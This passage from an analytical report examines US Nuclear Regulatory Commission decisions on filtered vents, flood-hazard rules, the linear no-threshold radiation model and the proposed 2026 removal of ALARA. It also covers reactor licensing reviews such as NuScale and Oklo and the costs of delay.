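|---|---|---|
| Lower doses to the public | $290,000 | $2.9 million |
| Lower doses to workers | $19,000 | $190,000 |
| Less damage outside the plant | $600,000 | $6.0 million |
| Less damage at the plant | $430,000 | $4.3 million |
| **Total benefit** | **$1.3 million** | **$13.4 million** |
| **Total cost** | **$16.1 million** | **$16.1 million** |

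On these figures, a filter would pay for itself only if severe accidents happened roughly once every 4,200 reactor-years, about 12 times as often as the staff's best estimate. That is close to the worldwide historical rate of meltdowns. The match is partly a coincidence, since the record mixes very different reactors, but it shows how much the result depends on the accuracy of the staff's estimate.

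The staff recommended filters anyway, citing the uncertainty and the importance of containment as a barrier. In March 2013 a majority of the commission declined to order them, as the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation for filtered vent* (2013) reported. The commission instead ordered stronger vents that would keep working after core damage, and told the staff to study filtering further. The stronger vents had also failed the numerical test, with benefits of about $780,000 against costs of $2 million, so the commissioners did not decide by the calculation alone.

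Commissioner Kristine Svinicki argued in 2012 that the chain of failures that would make a filter necessary was too long to occur at an American reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* replied that the chain was just as long for the vents, which she had voted to require. The reply is not quite fair to the 2012 order, which required vents meant to help before the core was damaged. It applies better to the 2013 order, where both the vent and the filter would be needed after core damage and the main difference between them was price.

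A more detailed study, *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (Satorius, 2015), reported that even without filters, the cancer risk to individuals was less than a tenth of the safety goal. The staff dropped their recommendation. That August the commission voted 3–1 against even asking for public comment on filters, according to a statement by Markey, by then a senator, in Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey* (2015).

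### The 2019 vote

The commission wanted to turn the 2012 orders into permanent rules. The staff's draft rule of December 2016 would have made plant owners protect the new portable equipment against flood and earthquake hazards, which the owners had recalculated with modern methods. It also included requirements for staffing, communications and drills.

On January 24, 2019, the commission removed these provisions and approved the rest by a 3–2 vote, as Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reported. The three votes in favor came from the commission's Republican majority, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019). In *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the commission addressed both tiers. It said that the 2012 orders already secured adequate protection and that no new information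 had changed that. It also saw no basis for finding that rules on staffing and drills would substantially increase safety. For floods and earthquakes, the NRC would continue to review plants one at a time and could order changes where needed.

Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran called the decision "nonsensical" because it let owners prepare only for hazards that engineers had typically calculated decades earlier. Burns pointed out that the Fukushima disaster had happened because the operator and the regulator ignored new knowledge about flooding. He added that some American plants' own analyses had identified floods larger than those they were originally designed for. In a letter to senators, Baran also warned that climate change would change the hazards further (NRC, 2019).

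The two sides disagreed about whether the commission had already settled the matter. In 2014 the staff asked the commission to confirm that plants must prepare for the updated flood hazards "to ensure reasonable assurance of adequate protection". The commission unanimously approved the staff's recommendation and later approved a proposed rule along the same lines. The majority replied in 2019 that a memorandum to the staff cannot impose requirements on companies, and that a proposed rule is only a proposal. They were right about the procedure but less convincing on safety. They argued that the updated hazard estimates were conservative and that the individual reviews would establish the actual hazards. That was a reason to wait for the reviews, but hardly a reason to drop the requirement.

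### Expertise and value judgments

Some of these questions are clearly for experts to answer. Elected officials have no special ability to estimate how high a flood could rise, how often a pump will fail or how much radioactive material a filter will catch.

Choosing 0.1 percent over 1 percent is a value judgment about how much risk people should have to accept from a power plant they may not have wanted, since nothing in engineering favors either figure. Measuring safety by deaths is also a value judgment. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, although radiation caused no prompt deaths among the public. Satorius acknowledged that filters would reduce the area of land too contaminated to live in and the number of people affected for the long term, but these benefits did not count toward the safety goals. He also reported that most countries were requiring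 filters at most of their plants, apparently because it was enough for them that filters would help in a severe accident.

Congress could write a risk limit into law, but it has left the choice to the commission. Individual members of Congress object to particular decisions. Exchange Monitor reported that Senators Tom Carper and Sheldon Whitehouse pressed the commissioners about the 2019 rule in a letter and at a hearing.

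President Trump also claimed part of the decision in a 2025 order that told the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" and concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* and draft guidance that would sort possible accidents into categories by numerical thresholds. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency aimed to have the commission review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Even with data showing roughly how rare an event is, someone still has to decide how rare it must be before a plant needs less protection against it.

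The same proposal would let companies build reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of "societal risks and societal benefits" justified it. This seems to conflict with the principle that the need for a plant does not make it safer. Under the 1987 ruling, the NRC could probably weigh such benefits only after finding, without considering them, that the plant gave adequate protection.

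Elected officials could set the acceptable level of risk in advance and have the commission apply it. This would make the value judgment public and keep politicians from relaxing the standard for a favored plant. But a risk limit alone would not be enough, because the staff would still decide how cautious their assumptions should be, and that choice can determine whether a plant has to install equipment such as filters. In the analysis of filters, when the staff assumed that water inside the plant would trap much less radioactive material, the estimated benefit from avoiding damage outside the plant rose from $600,000 to $11.6 million per reactor.

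## Radiation limits: the linear no-threshold model and the duty to keep doses low

When the NRC staff put a dollar value on the radiation that a filter would keep away from the public, they used the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is free of risk. The NRC's radiation rules combine this model with fixed dose limits and a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the limits. In July 2026, the NRC proposed keeping LNT and dropping the ALARA duty, a little over a year after President Trump had ordered it to reconsider both.

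### The model and its arithmetic

For fatal cancer, the model is a straight line that starts at zero:

added risk = slope × dose

A common value for the slope is 5 percent per sievert, or 5 in 10,000 per rem (one sievert is 100 rem). The NRC considers this figure widely accepted and probably cautious. Its rules normally limit the dose a licensed facility may give a member of the public to 0.1 rem a year. That dose adds 5/10,000 × 0.1, or 1 in 20,000, to a person's risk of dying of cancer. The risk is already about 20 percent, so out of 20,000 people, about 4,000 would die of cancer without the extra radiation and 4,001 with it.

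Someone who received 0.1 rem every year for 70 years would accumulate 7 rem, which raises the risk from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. The limit for workers is higher, at 5 rem a year. A worker who received that much for 40 years would accumulate 200 rem, and under the model, that would add 10 percentage points to the risk. Very few workers come near the limit.

The model applies to cancer and other effects that occur at random. A larger dose makes them more likely but no more severe. Skin burns and similar tissue damage appear only above a threshold dose, so a limit below that threshold prevents them. Nobody has found a threshold for cancer, so any limit leaves some calculated risk. When the NRC last overhauled its radiation rules, in 1991, it set the workers' limit so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries.

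One extra death among 20,000 people is impossible to detect, because two groups of that size would typically differ by about 80 cancer deaths by chance. Each group would need about 500 million people for the effect of 0.1 rem to be twice the typical chance difference. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the dose, so at 10 rem about 50,000 people per group would be enough. Researchers also have to allow for smoking, diet and general health, since a slight difference in smoking between two groups can easily outweigh the effect of a small dose.

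Scientists therefore estimate the slope mainly from people who received larger doses, often within seconds. Cells can repair some of the damage when a dose arrives slowly, so scientists often divide the slope by a "dose and dose rate effectiveness factor". The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, uses a factor of 2. A committee of the US National Academies chose 1.5 in 2006. The figure of 5 percent per sievert already includes the ICRP's correction and would be about 10 percent without it. The correction makes the line less steep, but the model still assigns some risk to every dose above zero.

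### What the studies have found

The most influential evidence comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs since 1950. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from where the person had been and what had shielded them. Kotaro Ozasa and colleagues (2012) analyzed deaths among 86,611 survivors up to 2003. About 10,900 had died of solid cancers (cancers not of the blood), and the researchers attributed roughly 500 of these to radiation. For people exposed at age 30, the death rate from solid cancer at age 70 rose by 42 percent per gray. The gray measures absorbed energy, and for gamma rays one gray equals one sievert, or 100 rem. The best estimate of a threshold dose was zero.

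Risk among the survivors is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, where most of the survivors' doses fall, chance and small biases increasingly hide any effect, so the study cannot establish the risk there. The ICRP, in a passage the NRC quotes, calls the support for LNT from such studies "considerable, although not decisive". A later analysis of new cancer cases, published in 2017, found that risk rose with dose in a straight line for women but curved upward for men, which would mean less risk per rem for men at low doses than at high ones.

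The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) is closer to the conditions that the NRC regulates, because its subjects received small doses over many years. In the medical journal *BMJ*, David Richardson and colleagues (2023) analyzed 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States whose employers had monitored their doses. Of the 103,553 who had died, 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. Restricting the analysis to cumulative doses below 10 rem roughly doubled the estimate but made it much less certain.

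Raising a baseline risk of 20 percent by 52 percent per gray adds very roughly 10 percentage points per gray, twice the standard slope. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that a slow dose does half as much harm as a sudden one. Its main weakness is the lack of direct information on smoking, but excluding lung cancer from the analysis changed the result only modestly.

More recent studies also found effects at low doses. In 2024 the INWORKS team reported in *The Lancet Haematology* that deaths from most types of leukemia rose by about 270 percent per gray, though this means few additional deaths because leukemia is rare. Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2025), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, studied 3.7 million children in the United States and Ontario and attributed about a tenth of their blood cancers to medical scans. This result is harder to interpret because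 children who need scans may already be less healthy. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) mentions the Million Person Study of American radiation workers, whose results published so far support a linear relationship for some cancers.

### The case for a threshold

Opponents of LNT argue that extrapolating in a straight line from high doses ignores how the body responds to low ones. Cells repair damaged DNA, damaged cells can destroy themselves, and some experiments suggest that a small dose prepares cells to withstand a larger one. If these defenses could repair or remove all the damage from a low dose, there would be a threshold below which radiation caused no cancer. Some scientists even argue that low doses are beneficial, an idea known as hormesis.

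Places with high natural radiation provide some support for doubting the linear no-threshold model. On the coast of Kerala in India, where the sand contains thorium, Raghu Ram Nair and colleagues (2009) followed 69,958 residents and found no increase in cancer with dose. Their best estimate was a decrease of 13 percent per gray, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a decrease of 58 percent to an increase of 46 percent. The study could therefore have missed an effect close to the one in the atomic bomb survivors.

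The biological argument for a threshold is also incomplete. NRC staff explained in 2012 that a threshold would require either DNA repair to work perfectly at low doses or a single track of radiation to be unable to cause any effect. The body's later defenses against tumors are efficient, but some cancers get past them. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. A threshold that low would greatly change the calculated risk for a plant's neighbors, but it would matter much less for a worker who received close to the annual limit of 5 rem.

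The NRC formally considered these arguments after receiving three petitions in February 2015. The petitioners wanted it to stop basing its standards on LNT, abolish ALARA and raise the workers' limit from 5 to 10 rem a year. They also asked it to raise the public limit to match and to end the lower limits for children, pregnant women and embryos, which would have allowed a child to receive 100 times the current public limit. The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021, finding "no compelling evidence" that hormesis was a valid basis for radiation protection. None of the national or international scientific advisory bodies supported using it that way.

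Doses well below 10 rem probably cause some cancer, but the evidence does not show that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero. The NRC acknowledged this in 1991, when it wrote that effects at very low doses were "not firmly established". It adopted LNT as policy because nobody had convincingly shown a threshold. That choice put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to treat a small dose as harmless.

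### From the model to a duty

If every dose carries some risk, every reduction in dose has some benefit, even when a company has already met the legal limit. The ICRP recommended in 1959 that doses be "as low as practicable", and American regulations adopted the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle in 1971. Companies that hold an NRC license must make every reasonable effort to keep doses below the limits, taking account of cost and practicality.

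The regulations do not define the point at which further effort becomes unreasonable. In its 2021 denial, the NRC said a company complied if it had reasonable measures to track doses and, where necessary, reduce them. The company did not have to reach the lowest possible dose or try every available method. But an inspector could ask why it had not taken one more precaution, and the company might find it easier to take the precaution than to argue.

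The American Nuclear Society complains that ALARA "often results in a practice of dose minimization" rather than a balance of costs and benefits (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave an example of how this can backfire (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). A worker who enters an area with airborne radioactive material may put on a respirator and full protective clothing. The equipment slows the work and can cause heat stress, which may be more dangerous than the radiation the equipment keeps out.

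ALARA has also allowed the NRC to keep a dose limit for workers that is high by international standards. The ICRP now recommends that workers' doses average no more than 2 rem a year over five years. The NRC declined to adopt that figure in 1991, and in 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to start work on a lower limit. The agency had earlier found that matching the ICRP was not worth the cost, partly because workers already received less than 2 rem, which was at least partly a result of ALARA.

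### The price of a person-rem

The NRC has a dollar figure that could mark the point where companies may stop reducing doses, but it uses the figure in its own cost-benefit studies and has not made it binding on companies. The figure is $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. To calculate it, the NRC took the amount people are willing to pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled this up to one whole death, which gave about $9 million, and multiplied by the cancer risk per rem. It used a risk slightly above 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. At exactly 5 deaths, the $5,200 figure would imply about $10.4 million per death averted.

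Suppose a repair would give ten workers 0.8 rem each, and temporary lead shielding would reduce this to 0.3 rem. The shielding would avert 10 × 0.5 = 5 person-rem, so it is worth up to 5 × $5,200 = $26,000. If the people who install it receive 1 person-rem between them, the net reduction is 4 person-rem, and the shielding is worth up to $20,800.

If the staff had valued avoided radiation doses at $5,200 per person-rem instead of the $2,000 it used in 2012, the benefit of a filter from lower public doses would have been about $750,000 per reactor, still far below the filter's cost.

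According to the NRC, the amounts power companies spend to avoid doses vary widely and generally "significantly exceed" its own value. The proposed rule gives no figure. For a public meeting in August 2026, the NRC (2026) prepared a chart comparing industry spending with its benchmark, but the spending data came from a 2010 survey that is not public. These data are weak support for one of the main arguments against ALARA. The NRC's own value was also still $2,000 at the time of the survey.

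Companies would probably continue some of this spending without ALARA, so high spending does not prove that regulators forced them to waste money. Work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive because companies must restrict access and carry out more surveys, so lowering doses can save money. Plant operators also compare their total worker doses with one another through their own industry organizations.

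### What the NRC proposed in July 2026

In his 2025 order, President Trump wrote that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". His example was that plants had to protect people from doses below natural background radiation, which gives the average American about 0.3 rem a year. This comparison does not show that such doses are harmless. Under LNT, natural radiation also causes cancer, and companies can choose how much they add to a dose that people mostly cannot avoid.

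The order directed the NRC to consider replacing the model with fixed limits below which no further precautions would be necessary. The NRC concluded that the science did not support such limits for cancer. It kept LNT because it knew of no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". It also declined to raise the general dose limits, although the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory had recommended in July 2025 that it do so.

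ALARA would disappear from the regulations, except in one passage that has to match another agency's wording. A "graded approach to dose management" would replace it, with companies taking more precautions as doses rise. Companies would still have to train workers who could receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the individual doses of those who could receive more than 0.5 rem. The NRC also plans to issue guidance that would let a company decline a further precaution costing more than $5,200 per person-rem. Companies would not have to analyze doses to members of the public that are expected to be below 0.025 rem a year.

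The $5,200 figure depends on LNT, because avoiding doses below the limits would be worth nothing if those doses were harmless. The NRC would in effect keep the calculation behind ALARA and attach a dollar value to it, but change the legal purpose of the duty. Companies must now try to reduce doses below the limits, whereas under the new definition they would take precautions to avoid exceeding the limits.

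Several numerical criteria would also become looser.

| | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 5 rem a year, with a little-used exception for special tasks | 5 rem a year, or up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year total stays within 25 rem |
| Public | 0.1 rem a year, or up to 0.5 rem with NRC permission | 0.1 rem a year, or more with NRC permission and no fixed ceiling |
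| Radioactive emissions | 0.01 rem a year to the most exposed neighbor | 0.025 rem a year |
| Less severe accidents in safety analyses | 2.5 or 6.3 rem, depending on the accident | 10 rem |
| Caregivers of patients sent home after radioactive treatment | 0.5 rem | 5 rem per course of treatment |

The emissions figure is the dose to a hypothetical person who lives close to the plant and eats local food. Over 70 years, the current figure adds about 3.5 in 10,000 to that person's risk of fatal cancer, and the proposed one would add about 9 in 10,000. A company that exceeded 0.025 rem would have to consider corrective action, but if this cost too much, it could propose a higher figure for itself, below the public limit of 0.1 rem. Existing facilities may not need the higher limit on emissions. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed air emissions from 412 facilities for its own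 rule, it found that most caused doses of no more than 0.001 rem a year and none exceeded 0.01 rem.

The accident criteria are doses that the NRC uses to judge a plant's design. For the most serious hypothetical accident, the calculated dose to someone near the site may be up to 25 rem. More likely accidents have had to meet stricter criteria, so that they do less harm. The NRC wants to use 10 rem for all of these, partly because companies and its own staff spend a lot of effort on calculations near the lower figures. It also argues that estimates of the cancer risk below 10 rem are reasonably likely to be too high. The proposal does not mention the INWORKS results for doses below 10 rem, which suggest the opposite.

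The NRC estimates that the new rules would save the industry $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and the NRC itself $704,000. Even if all the industry's savings went to the country's 94 power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The NRC says some benefits are impossible to quantify. Chairman Ho Nieh expects the main effect to be on new designs, whose developers face a "moving target" when they decide how much shielding to build (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*). This is plausible, since shielding is easier to change in a design than in a finished plant, but the NRC's estimate does not show how much new designs would save.

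### Whether doses would rise

Nieh argues in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that the NRC is not lowering safety standards, because the dose limits stay the same and clearer requirements can help engineers design for safety. The nuclear industry's trade association told McDermott that plants would keep trying to reduce doses. The NRC expects its remaining requirements and normal industry practice to keep doses far below the limits.

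The Union of Concerned Scientists objects to keeping LNT while removing the duty to keep doses low, which follows from it. In the group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), Ed Lyman argued that workers and the public could receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". The group's statement that no level of radiation is safe goes further than the evidence, because LNT remains an assumption at very low doses. But its objection to the proposal does not depend on certainty about those doses, because the NRC itself accepts LNT as the best available basis for regulation, and under LNT higher doses mean more cancer.

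Lyman and the American Nuclear Society agree that ALARA is supposed to balance doses against costs. Lyman told McDermott that the NRC should improve ALARA, and Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, said she had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" and keep the principle. The NRC considered clarifying ALARA but decided against it because the agency did not expect the effect to last. It thought companies and inspectors had grown too used to reducing doses whenever they could.

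Higley, speaking for herself, liked some parts of the proposal but saw problems in others, mainly the workers' limit. Average doses have stayed well below 5 rem a year with ALARA in place, and she suggested that without it the United States might need to follow the ICRP's recommendation of 2 rem. This seems to be the strongest criticism of the proposal. Over a 40-year career, 5 rem a year adds 10 percentage points to the calculated risk of fatal cancer, compared with 4 points for 2 rem. A high limit with a duty to stay well below it would be reasonable, as would a lower limit without that duty, but the NRC proposes a high limit with a weaker duty.

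Two radiation safety specialists interviewed by Nuclear News also gave mixed reviews. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University favors a graded approach but would give workers individual dosimeters at 0.1 rem a year instead of 0.5. She also opposes letting workers exceed the annual limit without considering their lifetime doses. Under the current exception for special tasks, a company must check a worker's lifetime record, and no company has used the exception since the NRC created it in 1991. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agreed that people had misinterpreted ALARA, but he called the projected savings "quite small". If doses rose even slightly, workers might ask for higher pay, and the raises might cancel out the savings. He also pointed out that very low emissions make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbors.

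### Precaution under political pressure

The rule does not appear to be final yet. The order required final rules by November 23, 2026, and in March NRC officials said they were on track to meet that deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September 1, the planned date for the radiation rule had moved to February 17, 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

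The Energy Department moved faster, removing ALARA from its own regulations without a public rulemaking, Zhang reported. Those regulations cover the department's reactors and some that private contractors run for it, including the reactors in its new pilot program. Not everyone who supports nuclear power supports looser radiation rules. Representative Diana DeGette, an original co-sponsor of the 2024 law to speed up nuclear licensing, called ALARA "a foundational safeguard" in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026).

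The NRC wrote the proposal in private before opening it to public comment. In a February 2026 letter, which the NRC released, Nieh told an association of state radiation regulators that the work was "currently nonpublic" because of new White House review requirements. The states would have to apply many of the new rules themselves. After publication, the public had 47 days to comment on a document of about 180 pages. In Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), an NRC official explained that the agency refused requests for more time because a delay would "compromise our ability to deliver on the executive order". In Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), former EPA staff asked the NRC to redo the whole proposal or abandon it.

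Despite this pressure, the NRC contradicted the president on the central scientific question by keeping LNT. The ICRP and the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements supported its position, as both still rely on the model. The NRC had also published its own reasons for keeping LNT in 2021, so if it had abandoned the model, it would have had to explain to a court what had changed. In *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, a law firm's analysis for clients, Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) argue that keeping LNT makes the rule more likely to survive a legal challenge, because little new evidence against the model has appeared since 2021.

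ALARA was easier to challenge than the linear no-threshold model, because what counts as "reasonable" is a judgment about practice, and the NRC could reinterpret its own experience more easily than it could dismiss decades of cancer studies. In 2021 it answered the complaint about excessive costs by explaining that ALARA did not require the lowest possible dose. In 2026 it said that this explanation "remains true today", but that companies and inspectors had not followed it consistently. The president did not invent the complaint, which is old and shared by some independent specialists, but the NRC offered little new evidence that the problem had become worse. Its proposal also cites other reasons for urgency, including a declared energy emergency and global competition in artificial intelligence, which have no bearing on how much radiation is harmful.

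The NRC also treated uncertainty one-sidedly. It used doubts about low-dose risk to justify higher emissions and looser accident criteria, and cited evidence that cells adapt to small doses. Bahadori found the response generally consistent with current science but noted that it left out key studies supporting LNT. Given the same uncertainty, the risk could also be higher than the standard slope predicts, as the INWORKS results suggest.

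In this case, a precaution with a number seems to have been easier to defend. The NRC kept the general dose limits, and anyone can see when a later proposal would change them. The duty to do what is reasonable was harder to defend because people disagreed about what it required. The new system would set a clearer stopping point, but the $5,200 figure would appear only in guidance, which the NRC can change more easily than a regulation. A future commission that wanted companies to spend less on avoiding radiation could lower the figure without changing the dose limits.

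## Reactor licensing and the charge of over-caution

The complaint that the NRC is too cautious is mostly about new reactors. A company cannot build one without the agency's permission, and it pays the agency by the hour during the review. Since 1978, very few companies have both received permission to build a reactor and finished building it.

### How the staff review an application

A review usually starts before the company applies, when it meets the NRC staff to explain its design. The company may also ask the staff to approve a single method or feature in advance by submitting a "topical report". After the company applies, the staff spend two or three months checking whether the application is complete enough to review.

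Specialists then work through the design system by system. If they cannot tell whether something is safe, they send the company a formal request for additional information. The company may have to run new calculations or tests, and its answer can lead to another round of questions. The staff also audit the company's internal documents, which settles some points without a formal request. They set out their conclusions in a safety evaluation, which the ACRS reviews. Meanwhile, other staff study the environmental effects. The commissioners then hold a hearing, even if nobody has contested the application, and vote.

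The traditional two-step route lets a company start building before it has finished the design, but the NRC may then demand changes to a half-built plant, or the finished plant may never run. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial operation, largely because the state and county refused to take part in evacuation planning.

In 1989 the NRC created the combined license to reduce this risk. A developer can first have a design certified for use anywhere in the country, and a utility can then apply for a single license to build and operate it at a particular site. The drawback is that the design has to be finished much earlier.

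### Hourly fees and the cost of delay

The NRC's standard rate is $337 an hour, according to *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The NRC calculated it by dividing $788.9 million in salaries and overhead by the 2.34 million hours it expected its staff to spend directly on regulatory work. Developers of advanced reactors pay $154 because Congress removed the overhead from their rate. The standard rate rose from $318 the year before, mainly because employees had left and the NRC had to spread nearly the same overhead over fewer hours.

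In his 2025 order, President Trump accused the NRC of drawing out reviews in ways that "maximize fees". The agency has less to gain from this than the accusation suggests, because Congress sets its budget and it has to recover nearly all of that from the industry however long the reviews take. For 2026 it expected $188 million from service fees, such as those for licensing and inspections, and $631 million from annual fees, including about $5.6 million from each operating reactor. If applicants pay more in service fees, operating plants pay less in annual fees. But the NRC also has little financial reason to hurry, since the industry covers the cost of longer reviews.

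The NRC's review fees are a small part of the cost of developing a reactor. Bradford (2015) wrote in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* that designers of large reactors had paid the NRC about $50 million to $75 million for certification. Other quoted figures, from $800 million to $2 billion, mostly covered developing and testing the designs. Bradford managed advanced reactor work at the NRC. Her distinction between fees and development costs is a little too neat, because a company may run some of its tests only to satisfy the regulator. In a comment on the article, Rod Adams, who had once run a reactor company, complained that a developer with an unfamiliar design might pay $5,600 an hour to teach 20 regulators how it worked.

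Delay can cost far more than the fees. Before construction, the developer pays its engineers while it has nothing to sell. Once construction begins, interest builds up. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion and the owner borrows the money in equal amounts at the end of each year. At 4 percent interest, the owner owes $5.4 billion if construction takes five years and $6.0 billion if it takes ten. At 12 percent, the figures are $6.4 billion and $8.8 billion. The five-year delay adds $0.6 billion at 4 percent and $2.4 billion at 12 percent.

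Shareholders bear this cost if the owner sells power in a competitive market, but customers often pay it where a state sets electricity prices. Georgia let its main utility charge customers for financing the Vogtle reactors years before the reactors produced any power.

### Two reactors since 1978

President Trump made the strongest form of the charge of over-caution in his executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorized 133 reactors that were later completed, but only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The president wrote that the NRC had tried to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without properly considering the downsides, and that other energy sources carry risks too, such as air pollution. This is a serious argument, because if the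 NRC delays a reactor and a coal plant runs in its place, the pollution may kill people whose deaths do not appear in any reactor safety analysis.

The counts are accurate, but the decline began before the NRC could have caused it. Utilities eventually canceled every American reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978 and ordered no more until the 2000s. The NRC opened only in 1975, and the plants it issued permits for through 1978 that utilities later finished had all been ordered before 1974. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but after the 1973 oil crisis the growth rate fell by more than half, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned.

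The NRC has also approved many more reactors than companies have built. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) reports that the agency completed combined license reviews for 14 reactors. Two of them, at the Vogtle plant, now operate. The owners of two others, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, abandoned them half-built in 2017 after the designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. Companies never started building the other ten.

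The Vogtle license took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, and natural gas became much cheaper in the meantime. If the agency had worked faster, some utilities might have received their licenses before gas prices fell and committed to building. They might have regretted it, though, because the two projects that did start went badly over budget.

### NuScale's 42 months

Critics of the NRC often cite its review of a small reactor from NuScale, an Oregon company. NuScale applied for certification on December 31, 2016, with an application of more than 12,000 pages, and gave the NRC's auditors over 2 million pages of supporting information. The company said it spent more than $500 million preparing the application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*.

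The NRC's fees were much lower. In a 2018 letter available from the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote that NuScale had paid $29 million after 14 months of review and expected a final bill of $55 million to $65 million. NuScale had already paid $12 million over eight years of discussions before applying. The association considered this too much for a design with a third as many safety systems as existing plants, and complained that NRC staff had asked for more information than they needed to establish that the design provided adequate protection.

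The NRC staff finished reviewing NuScale's design in August 2020, within the 42 months they had planned, but meeting that schedule is little evidence that it was reasonable. The reactor was a smaller, simpler version of the most common type in the world, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* argued that less familiar designs would have an even harder time. A NuScale executive blamed most of the company's difficulties on the NRC's limited experience with new technology, according to Reuters Events' *NuScale outlines 'challenges' faced in meeting NRC regulations on SMR design*.

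In its own study of the review, the NRC blamed both sides. NuScale had applied before it finished designing the required piping or testing an important valve in the emergency cooling system, and the tests led to numerous design changes during the review. NuScale also had to address the possibility that emergency cooling would redistribute the boron in the reactor's water. Boron absorbs neutrons, and a shortage of it in the core could restart the nuclear reaction, so it is hard to call questions about this excessive.

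But the study also found that most of the NRC's reviews of new designs and combined licenses since the 1990s had run late or used a great deal of staff time. The agency had not routinely estimated how many hours a review should take or managed the work to stay within that estimate. Without estimates, managers could not easily tell whether another round of questions was worth the time.

NuScale's certification did not lead to a plant. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* reported that the company's cost targets were rising even as it received the certification. In November 2023 NuScale and a group of Utah utilities canceled their first project because too few customers had signed up for the power.

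### Why the NRC rejected Oklo

Oklo, a California company, applied in March 2020 for a combined license to build a very small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. The NRC denied the application in January 2022. Supporters of nuclear power saw this as evidence that the agency could not handle new technology.

The NRC's *Oklo Inc* (2022), the letter denying the application, describes a review that barely got started. The staff noticed large gaps in June 2020. They would normally have declined to accept such an application, but they agreed to spend five months settling four basic issues before setting a full schedule. They never settled two of these:

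- Oklo had proposed a new way to identify the worst accident that could plausibly happen, but had not explained in enough detail how it reached its results.
- Oklo maintained that Aurora did not need any safety-grade equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. The staff wanted the technical basis for this.

The staff held public meetings, sent written questions and audited Oklo's documents, but found that the answers mostly repeated concepts from the application. In December 2020 Oklo asked them to pause the review. It submitted two reports in July 2021 and revised them in October, but the staff decided the revisions still lacked substantive new information.

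This is the NRC's account, though the letter gives dates and cites documents for each step. An advanced reactor might need less safety equipment than a conventional one, but a company that claims this has to show why. The NRC made no finding that Aurora was unsafe, and it invited Oklo to apply again. The agency could reasonably have turned the application away in June 2020. Its attempt to be flexible prolonged the process by a year and a half for both sides.

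### What construction cost studies can show

Even if the NRC approved every application quickly, its safety rules could make reactors too expensive to build. Several studies have tried to explain why reactor costs rose.

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, of 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs nearly tripled for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Many plants still under construction at the time of the accident ended up much more expensive. Costs rose more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive as countries build more of it.

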